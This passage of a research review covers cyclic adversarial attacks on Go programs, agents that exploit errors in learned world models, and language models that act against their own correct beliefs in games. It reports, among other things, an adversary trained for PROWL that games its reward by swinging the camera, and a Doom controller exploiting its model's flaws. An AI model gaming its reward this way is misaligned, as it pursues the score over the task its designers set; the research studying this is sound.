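To test it, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer. This network divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer. The program learned entirely from self-play. They estimated that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

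The transformer was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer, and found this the easiest of the cyclic attacks to carry out.

The next table compares the attacks in Tseng and colleagues' study. Compute is the total used to train each adversary, including any earlier versions it started from, as a share of the total used to train the program it attacked.

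| Program attacked | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
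| After nine rounds | First separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second separate adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer had little training and its attacker started from an adversary that had already trained for a long time. The additional training against the transformer took about 73% as much compute as the transformer's own training.

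### Why the networks misjudge rings

Wu gives the most detailed explanation, which begins with the rarity of these positions. In a 2023 discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one in a thousand games. This is an expert's estimate rather than a count, but adding such positions to a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games dramatically changed many of KataGo's judgements within two months, which suggests that its earlier training had included very few of them.

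Ordinary self-play doesn't seem to correct the problem as a program gets stronger. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer, and a convolutional network they trained for comparison, at several stages of training. Both became vulnerable early on and showed no sign of becoming less so.

In his second step, Wu suggests that a convolutional network judges whether a group is safe by counting its liberties, passing a running total from stone to stone. A stone might receive a total of three from its eastern neighbour, add one liberty of its own and pass four on to the west. This works for a line of stones, even if it branches. In a ring, however, the total can travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with eight liberties could then seem to have sixteen, and the network would rate it as safe when it was close to capture.

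To avoid counting liberties twice, the network would have to track which ones it had already included. That is harder to learn, and it would make no difference in more than 99.9% of games. The simpler count would therefore be a shortcut, like relying on the opponent's paddle in Pong.

Several tests support the claim that the closed ring causes the error. Wu edited positions to break the ring while keeping the stones inside surrounded, and KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Tseng and colleagues found the same in the transformer, using a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black should win. At 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

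Wang and colleagues compared the activity in KataGo's network for a position with a ring and for the same position with the ring broken. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 it differed strongly in a few places. Retraining against the cyclic attack had changed the activity in those places in a similar way to breaking the ring.

None of these tests shows that the network is counting liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data was the main reason for the failure, but said he had no direct evidence for the particular counting method. The transformer result has since weakened the convolutional-network part of his explanation, but it doesn't rule out double counting, because a transformer could learn the same simple rule if its training games rarely included a ring that exposed the mistake.

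Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, now that convolution has apparently been ruled out. An agent that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may stop exploring and never learn that its way of judging groups fails for rings. They didn't test this by training a strong program another way.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that self-play isn't the whole cause. The researchers trained two networks for the full-sized board on a million games between strong human players. Using 24 of the cyclic adversary's games, they measured an "attack probability" of 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. So a network trained on human games can have the same weakness, perhaps because rings are rare in those games too. The results also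 suggest that the right architecture can help a lot, although Tseng and colleagues' transformer didn't solve the problem.

Finally, search depends on the same networks. If the value network rates a ring as safe, a move that rescues it looks like a wasted turn, and a low probability from the policy network can leave that move almost unexplored. The capture may also be many moves away, so the search has to look far ahead to reach a position that the value network evaluates correctly.

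Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged decisive positions more accurately with more search, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer got the 11-by-11 position right at 2,048 visits. Pelrine also reports that the attack is more likely to succeed the less the program searches near the ring, so the attacker tries to keep the danger hidden for as long as possible. This report comes from playing experience and is weaker evidence than the edited positions.

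### What the defences did achieve

Retraining does protect against particular attacks, and it takes much less compute than finding them. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to defend itself took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), while training the adversaries took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle is the amount of compute needed to find those attacks.

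The defences also made new attacks harder to find. Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each gain in win rate against retrained networks than against the original. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues separately trained two adversaries, and both stopped improving before they could win often against the network at 4,096 visits. A better attack was possible, since the ninth adversary won 42% of games against the same network even when the network used sixteen times as much search.

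More search lowered the win rate of every attack and made the gift attack and the two separate attacks almost useless. But it was an inefficient defence against the strongest cyclic adversaries, because KataGo needed a larger increase in search to overcome them than to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget.

In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu also warned against reading much into the particular ring that each adversary used. Rings can differ in size, number of liberties, whether the stones inside can survive, and many other ways, so there are a huge number of combinations. An adversary that finds one winning combination gains little by finding others. On this reading, a "new" cyclic attack is another case of the old weakness. This makes the list of attacks less impressive, but it also helps explain why retraining on some of them leaves so many others working.

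Go is far too complex for perfect play, so every program must have some weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues therefore require only that a program not lose games that a person with ordinary skill could save by taking over at the crucial moment. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur could almost always save the game from these attacks, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring. In Scientific American, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

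### Networks released since May 2024

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site lists a larger and stronger series that began that month, and an even larger network, released in April 2026, that now has the highest rating. In its announcement *Transformers are here*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei says KataGo has also released a transformer network that misreads fewer complicated fights.

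No one appears to have published results from training new adversaries against these networks, so the evidence that KataGo remains beatable extends only to May 2024. The failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer doesn't show whether KataGo's own transformer is vulnerable, because theirs trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 41,000 for KataGo's May 2024 network, and never on positions from cyclic attacks.

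## Errors in learned models and the plans that rely on them

When KataGo searches, it always gets the effect of a move right, because programmers gave it the rules of Go. It makes its mistakes when judging the resulting positions. An agent that plans with a learned model can also be wrong about what a move does. More search may then make its choices worse, because the agent has more chances to find a plan that works only in the model.

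### Model error, compounding error and exploitation

A model error is a wrong prediction about one step. For example, the model of a maze game may predict that a player who walks into a certain wall comes out on the other side.

Errors compound when the agent uses one prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and a single mistake makes every later prediction wrong. The model predicts 20 steps in a row correctly about 67% of the time.

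Model exploitation also requires a choice between plans. A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result, and a plan can have the best predicted result because the model is wrong about it. For example, if the model misses a wall in the maze and the route through that wall would be the shortest way out, a planner searching for the shortest route will choose it, even if the model is right about every other wall.

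An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that plan, even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.54 too high on average. With 100 plans the average overestimate is about 2.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule that the expected overestimate is the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one for each plan. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the "optimizer's curse".

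When the plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing by picking one the model overrates, though it expects too high a score. It loses points if the model is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose the agent also has a familiar plan worth 1 point, which the model estimates exactly, while the ten unfamiliar plans are each worth 0. At least one unfamiliar plan will look better than the familiar one about 82% of the time.

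A real network tends to make the same errors on similar plans, so its errors on a thousand plans are not a thousand independent draws. An error that raises every plan's estimate equally doesn't affect the choice of plan.

### Fireballs that vanish only in the learned game

The best-known early example of exploitation is the Doom agent that Ha and Schmidhuber built in 2018. The agent's controller trained on predictions from its memory component instead of on the real game. In the task, monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

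In some episodes of early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in certain ways. These tricks don't work in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the memory component's errors. The memory component had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches, and the controller earned a higher score by finding such situations. The controller also received the memory component's internal state as an input, which they compare to letting a player see the game engine's whole memory instead of just the screen.

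They addressed this by making the learned game more random. The memory component predicts a probability distribution for the next image code, and a setting called the temperature controls how much samples from it vary. At a higher temperature, a movement that puts out one fireball may fail to put out the next. The table shows the average survival times of controllers trained at different temperatures.

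| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. The controller trained at 1.30 survived for less time on average than the one trained at 1.15, but its results varied much less because it had learned a less risky strategy. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that too high a temperature makes the learned game too hard to learn anything from. Choosing the right temperature required tests in the real game, because scores in the learned game would have favoured the lowest one.

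The result at temperature 0.10 isn't really exploitation, however, because the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The samples never included the outcome in which a fireball forms, so the controller didn't have to search for a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are the clearer case, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often they occurred.

Researchers had written about "exploiting" a model's uncertainty since at least the 1990s. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), "model exploitation" became a standard term after the Doom work and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups the Doom case with agents that exploit bugs in hand-written simulators. It distinguishes both from reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward. In Doom, survival was the right goal, but the controller pursued it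 in an inaccurate model of the game.

### A model that only has to predict value

The Doom model learned to predict images in compressed form, including details that don't affect the score. MuZero's learned model only has to predict rewards, values and move probabilities, so it can leave out such details.

The principle behind this kind of training is value equivalence. It concerns a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, which assign a value to every position. A model is value equivalent to the real game if, for every policy and every value function v in these sets, it gives the same result as the game for

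E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv(sₖ) ].

The model only has to be right about one quantity, which is the reward the agent can expect from following the policy for k steps plus the value of the position sₖ it then reaches, with later amounts discounted by γ.

Whether a model is value equivalent depends on which policies are in the set. If none of them opens a certain door, a model can be value equivalent and still be completely wrong about what is behind it. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, fewer models qualify as value equivalent as the sets grow, until only the true model is left.

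*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how close MuZero comes to this ideal. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the game gave.

Even when the agents played normally, the error was close to zero for short sequences but grew with the number of steps. The longest sequences had ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, no longer than the sequences the model was trained to predict.

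The researchers next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. In all three games, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences that an agent was less likely to choose.

They also saved each agent's model at several stages of training and used each saved model to evaluate the agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the better policies that the agent learned later. A planner using such a model could consider a better way of playing and fail to rate it as better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

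### How the policy network protects the search

MuZero's search uses AlphaZero's selection rule, which favours moves with a high policy prior, the probability the policy network assigns to a move. To test the learned model without that guidance, He and colleagues ran a "free search" that gave every move the same prior. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result depended on the model alone.

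In Cart Pole, free search with the learned model worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the real game. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the policy prior restored, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was small compared with the improvement from planning in the real game. In Breakout, planning never beat the policy network.

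The policy prior helps because the policy network and the model learn from the same games, so most moves with a high prior also appeared often in the model's training data. When the search follows these moves, it stays where the model is accurate. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole early in training and found that the model's error along the searched paths was lower with the prior than without it.

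These experiments test the model rather than MuZero as it normally plays. With its value network in place, MuZero played much better with planning than without it throughout training. That advantage could come from the value network, the model or both. He and colleagues suspect that the model mainly gives the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, and does little to help it discover better play.

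Guei, Ju and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). They trained MuZero on 9-by-9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, with an additional network that turned its internal states back into boards or screens. These reconstructions became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, especially in the Atari games. They were also less accurate for positions from early in training, which the finished agent rarely reached.

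The search averages many value estimates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In Go, the averages were much more accurate than single estimates, probably because some estimates were too high and others too low. Averaging made no difference in Pong, where the errors mostly went in one direction. Guei and colleagues measured this in games the agent had actually played, where He and colleagues found the model most accurate. Errors may cancel less well in unusual lines of play.

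Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku. In Pong they made no difference, because the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated model errors eventually harm the search. That would fit the selection rule, in which the policy prior loses influence as visits accumulate and the search can drift towards moves the model predicts less accurately.

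An agent can also limit the damage by planning only a few steps ahead and replanning after every action. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes such a planner. In the task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright, the planner's predicted and actual returns were close, which suggests it wasn't exploiting errors in its model much. The test covered only this task, with three training runs and ten episodes for each.

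### When the game changes

The policy prior protects the agent from the model's errors by steering the search towards moves the agent has played before. If a rule change makes a formerly bad move the best one, the prior steers the search away from that move, and the model has learned little about the positions that follow it. This is an inference from the results of He and colleagues, who didn't test changed games.

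Earlier experiments by van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, give it some support. Their environment has two end points, the first with a reward of 4 and the second with a reward of 2, so the agent learns to head for the first. The researchers then cut the first reward to 1. They initially trained the agent on this change only from starting positions so close to the first end point that it couldn't leave the area, and then trained it in the whole environment.

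An ideal planner would need no further training, because it has already learned the way to the second end point and observed that the first is now worth less. The "LoCA regret" measures how far an agent falls short of this ideal by adding up its training steps from then on, weighted by how often it still fails to reach the second end point.

In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero's best regret on this task was about 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for a standard method that doesn't use a model. MuZero's model helped, but the agent still had to relearn something it could have worked out.

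The result depended on how much random noise the search added to the policy prior for the first move. Halving the noise raised the regret to 5,930, and doubling it raised the regret to 4,350. Some noise evidently helped the search try moves other than those it had previously favored, but with too much, MuZero no longer learned the task.

Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from predictions that assume the agent will keep behaving as it did before. In their test in a small grid world, an agent whose model predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680, while an agent whose model predicted where it would be after five steps of its usual behaviour had a regret of 34,770. The five-step predictions assumed the old route to the first end point, so they became wrong as soon as the agent needed a different route. It is uncertain whether this also explains MuZero's regret, and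 the researchers call for more experiments.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found that two other agents with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly to local changes. Outdated training data can be part of the cause. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) enabled DreamerV2 to adapt by deleting old records from the area where the agent was gathering new ones, so the model did not keep training on rewards that no longer applied.

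### Better predictions, worse control

More accurate predictions from a model do not always lead to better play. Researchers usually measure accuracy as an average over many situations, but the success of a plan can depend on a few of them.

The model learns to give a high probability to the next states in its data, but the planner uses it to earn as much reward as possible. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) name this problem in the title of their paper, *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

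They began with a Cart Pole model that let the planner earn a reward of 176. They then searched for changes to the network's last layer that would lower the planner's reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planner chose almost the same actions with the altered model except around one moment, but the difference there was enough to disrupt its control of the pole.

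This shows that a model can predict better and control worse, but not that ordinary training tends to produce such models. Lambert and colleagues' other results are more relevant to that question. They trained 1,000 models for Cart Pole and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. Models that assigned higher likelihood to data from expert play tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data from the full range of situations had no clear relationship to reward. When they trained Cart Pole models on such broad data, the planner's reward and the model's accuracy on new data peaked at very different points in training.

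Giving more weight to situations close to an expert's path helped when there was little training data, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. The planner also did worse when the data came only from very close to the path, because the model couldn't handle small deviations from it.

Value equivalence addresses the same mismatch by training the model on rewards and values. The model still needs broad data, though, as MuZero's errors on unfamiliar sequences show.

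### When an imperfect model must be exploitable

Experiments can't show whether a better training method would eliminate exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* approaches this question mathematically and defines exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let T be the real game's transition probabilities and T′ those of the learned model. Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in the real game, and J_T′(π) its expected discounted reward in the model. The two are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

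J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Suppose that dodging fireballs earns 900 points in the real game and 700 in the model, while wiggling on the spot earns 200 in the real game and 2,000 in the model. An agent that uses the model to choose the higher-scoring action will wiggle, and so earn 200 points in the real game instead of 900.

The theorem says that T and T′ are always exploitable under the following conditions:

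- The game has finitely many states and actions, and every state is reachable.
- Policies differ in value both in the real game and in the model.
- The model doesn't rank all policies exactly as the real game does.
- The set of policies contains an "open subset". This means that around some policy in the set, the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in any direction and still have a policy in the set.

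The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the expected reward in the game and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the game and the model must rank all policies the same way.

The title slightly overstates the result, because an imperfect model that ranks every policy correctly isn't exploitable. The theorem shows that any model that rates two policies as equal when one is better must also rank some other pair in the wrong order.

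Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem. But ranking two policies in the wrong order may not matter much in practice. The difference in reward may be tiny, or the planner may never evaluate the two policies. If both are nearly optimal in the real game, choosing the worse one reduces the reward only slightly.

The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let ε be the largest reversal a designer will accept. Let δ be the model's worst error, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that T and T′ give to any outcome of any action in any state. A reversal in which both differences exceed ε is impossible if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

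H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

For ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model whose error never exceeds 1% is then safe for a horizon of 11 steps. For a horizon of 100 steps, the error can be at most about 0.01%.

This explains why small errors matter more when an agent plans further ahead, but the guarantee is hard to use for a real game agent because the formula depends on the single worst error. If a model is perfect except that it confidently predicts something impossible in one rare state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only two steps.

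### Repairing the model

The usual defence against model errors is to make the planner cautious, for example by penalising plans that pass through states where several models disagree. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) object that this also keeps the agent from using the model beyond familiar situations. They propose correcting the model with people's judgements of what is physically realistic.

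In their method, a person compares two imagined transitions and chooses the more realistic one. The question must not be which one is better for the player, because a route through a wall may be the fastest way to the goal. If ℓ is the log-probability that the model gives to a transition, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first one is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)).

Training adjusts the model so that its predictions match the answers, which makes realistic transitions more probable. RENEW trains three models and collects more answers about states where the models disagree.

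The researchers first trained models of simple mazes on 500 recorded transitions each and then repaired them with 1,600 comparisons. In 10-by-10 mazes, RENEW raised the share of transitions the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, while choosing the states evenly raised it to 93.2%. In 20-by-20 mazes, RENEW reached 94.9% and even selection 93.2%. In Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons with even selection made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

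In these experiments, a program rather than a person chose the transition closer to the real game, so the answers contained none of the mistakes people would make. Each comparison also carries little information. When learning a game from scratch, the method needed about a million comparisons to reach an error similar to that of ordinary training on 1,000 recorded transitions.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the model's accuracy rather than the success of its plans. A maze model that gets 97% of transitions right may still show a gap where the maze has a solid wall, and a planner looking for the shortest route is likely to find it. Disagreement between the three models won't reveal this error if all three make it.

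Another approach is to send an agent into the real game to look for the model's errors. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) did this with a video model of Minecraft, which predicts the next images from earlier ones and the player's actions. They first trained it on recordings of people looking for caves. They then trained an adversary to play Minecraft in ways that made the predicted video differ as much as possible from the real one. They trained the model on a mixture of the adversary's recordings and the original ones, and the adversary went on to look for the errors that remained.

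A control used the same amount of computation but collected its new recordings with a fixed policy that imitated human players. This separates the benefit of the adversary from the benefit of more training. The table shows average errors on 300 recordings of people doing three other Minecraft tasks. Image error is the difference between compressed versions of the predicted and real images, and motion error is the difference in how things move on the screen.

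| Model | Image error | Motion error |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.651 | 28.2 |
| Further training, fixed policy | 0.645 | 25.6 |
| Further training, adversary | 0.629 | 24.6 |

More training with the fixed policy accounts for most of the improvement in motion, while the adversary accounts for most of the improvement in the images. A second version of the method had 5.8% lower image error than the control on difficult recordings that other adversaries had found. The gains are modest, and Güzel and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also didn't test whether an agent plays Minecraft better with the improved model.

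The adversary could also exploit its own reward. The researchers penalised the adversary for departing from the human-like policy, to keep its behaviour realistic. When the penalty was too weak, the adversary learned to swing the camera around rapidly. This produced large prediction errors, but the model learned little from the recordings that was useful elsewhere.

A stronger penalty prevented this, but it also kept the adversary close to ordinary human play. A planner that departs further from human play could still reach errors that the adversary's search did not cover.

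## Agents that hold the right belief and act against it

An agent has a belief-action gap, also called a knowing-doing gap, when it fails to act on correct information that it holds or states. This differs from planning with a faulty learned model, where the agent chooses badly because it expects the wrong result. "Belief" here means an estimate of something the agent can't observe directly, such as an opponent's strategy or a hidden card. The evidence in this section comes from language models, because researchers can ask them for their estimates and compare the answers with their actions.

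### From a belief to the best action

In the simplest case, two players each choose A or B at the same time. The table shows one player's points, taken from a prompt that Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Player plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the opponent plays A with probability p, the player can expect

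A: 3.7p + 9.1(1 − p) = 9.1 − 5.4p

B: 8.5p + 4.2(1 − p) = 4.2 + 4.3p

A and B are equal at p ≈ 0.505, and above that B is better. If the opponent has played A in 14 of 20 rounds, p is about 0.7, which makes A worth 5.3 points and B 7.2. The estimate of p doesn't have to be exact, since any value above 0.505 leads to the same choice.

Suppose the player chooses A. If it had estimated p at 0.3, A was a sensible choice, but the player lacked information about its opponent. If it had estimated p at 0.7, it has a belief-action gap. Misreporting is a separate fault. A model's internal activity may indicate 0.7 while its stated estimate is 0.3, regardless of which action it then plays.

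A player may also explore, deliberately choosing an action that looks worse in order to learn something useful. That wouldn't justify playing A here, because the player sees the opponent's move either way. In many other games, a player has to try an action to find out what it does, so a fair test for the gap has to include the value of what the player could learn.

### Calculating the right choice and making another

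Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using bandit tasks, which resemble a row of slot machines. They tested Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. The model faces 5, 10 or 20 buttons and has 50 presses. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average.

A standard method for this task, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average reward. In the version the largest model wrote out, the score is

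average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. A button that nobody has pressed has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any.

The researchers told the largest model to write down the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. In 87% of the calculations, the right button got the highest score, which the researchers counted as correct even if the numbers were slightly off. But after a correct calculation, the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (64% according to the paper's introduction). In one case, the model had pressed only blue and green. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later, then pressed green again.

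These errors are less varied than the percentages suggest. A choice counts as greedy only if an untried button has a higher score, so a single neglected button can produce dozens of errors in one run of 50 presses. The result therefore shows a persistent tendency not to try new buttons, rather than a general inability to act on calculations. When the researchers made the models press every button once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as the UCB algorithm.

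Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, favouring reasoning that led to higher rewards. After training, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. With 10 buttons, the share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus point for each new button raised that share from 50% to 70%.

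The smallest model also improved at tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program. The prompt included a list of legal moves, and even after this improvement the model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent without that list.

After training, the two smaller models explored more and played better, but the results don't show that they acted on their own correct calculations more often. The paper concludes that training narrowed this knowing-doing gap, although the researchers measured the gap only in the 27-billion-weight model and report no results for that model after training.

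### What the network's activity contains

The bandit study relied on what the model wrote. Sobotka and colleagues also used probes to look for beliefs that the model doesn't state. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, on three games:

- matrix games like the one above, repeated against an opponent that chooses between A and B with fixed probabilities
- a three-player poker game in which each player holds one of 20 cards
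- The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to a secret word and one of them, who doesn't know the word, tries to blend in.

The probes read the network's activity just before it chose an action, and the researchers call the resulting estimate an internal belief. They also asked the model to give the same estimate in words, which they call its verbal belief. Internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had no trained probe and instead compared the network's activity with its representations of the possible words. A model can therefore hold more information than its verbal answers show.

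Some bad play still came from mistaken beliefs. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt described two types of opponent, and the model had to work out which it faced. Probes identified the right type more than 75% of the time in the larger models when the types differed only in how often they played A, but accuracy fell below 65% when each type also changed its habits between red and blue rounds.

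Beliefs also responded less to new evidence over time. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another plays it 63% of the time. When the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Llama's internal belief changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct updates fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two games.

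### How much the models lost

To measure the gap between belief and action, the researchers calculated the payoff each model would have received in 1,000 matrix games if it had always chosen the best action given its internal belief. That payoff was higher than the model's actual payoff in about 95% of games.

The 95% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it mostly measures how often the model's internal belief was good enough to identify the better action. The comparison is between a definite choice based on that belief and the probabilities the model gave to both actions. The definite choice does better whenever the belief points to the better action, since even a model that plays B 99% of the time when B is better loses a little through the other 1%.

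Llama's average score was only 34.4% of the way from random play to perfect play against the opponent's true strategy. If the stakes were the same in every game, a player who picked the better action about 67% of the time would do equally well. In the example above, this player would average 6.6 points instead of 7.2. The models still fell short of perfect play when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action.

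Part of Llama's loss came from a preference for the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was called A, but a much lower one when it was called B. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

Adding the internal belief to the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The models therefore needed more than a written statement of what their opponent was likely to do.

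The researchers also altered the model's internal beliefs directly by shifting the network's activity in the direction the probe had learned. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it makes when the new belief is true. In matrix games this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The result was close to chance for gpt-oss in poker, and also in The Chameleon, although there the researchers again had no trained probe to provide the direction.

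The gap is narrower in stronger models. Researchers can't read the internal activity of closed models, so Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' play with the beliefs they stated. With two actions to choose from, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by acting on its stated belief in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%, although the game was still very simple. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning before answering, mostly avoided the letter bias. The study reports no payoff comparison for these two, so it doesn't show how well they acted on their beliefs.

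### Was the information usable?

A probe may find information in a form that the network can't use when it chooses an action. For example, the board decoded from Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks had little influence on the moves the networks chose.

Sobotka and colleagues first tested whether a predictor as simple as their probes could identify the opponent's type without the language model. They trained one on the moves and payoffs shown in the prompt, and it did no better than chance. The probes did well, so the language model must have done part of the computation needed to identify the type.

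For the opponent's strategy, however, the simple predictor was almost as accurate as the probe, because counting past moves gives a good estimate. The payoff comparison used the belief about the opponent's strategy, so it shows that the models did not use helpful information, but it is weaker evidence that they had already turned that information into an estimate of the strategy.

The researchers could still decode the information in the late layers, which is evidence against another explanation, that the network had it early and lost it before choosing. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, shortly before the next action did in layers 35 to 40. This order is consistent with the network inferring the type and then choosing, but it doesn't show that the choice depends on the type.

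The paper also argues that the network could easily access the information. Each part of the network begins by applying a linear map to the activity it receives, as a linear probe does. To use the information, though, the network must also have learned to apply the right map and combine the result with the payoffs. The matrix-game prompt required a single-letter answer, so the open models had to do this without writing out any steps. They may have had too little computation for the task, which is one of Millière and Rathkopf's explanations for failure in a competent model.

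The models' verbal beliefs avoid the problem with probes, and acting on them would also have led to better play. But each model stated its belief in reply to a separate question, so it may estimate the opponent's strategy when asked but not when choosing a move.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that they set out to measure this gap, in which accurate information is present but the decision process doesn't use it. That definition is reasonable, and an opponent can exploit the failure whatever its cause. But it doesn't tell a developer what to repair, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't located the failure within the network.

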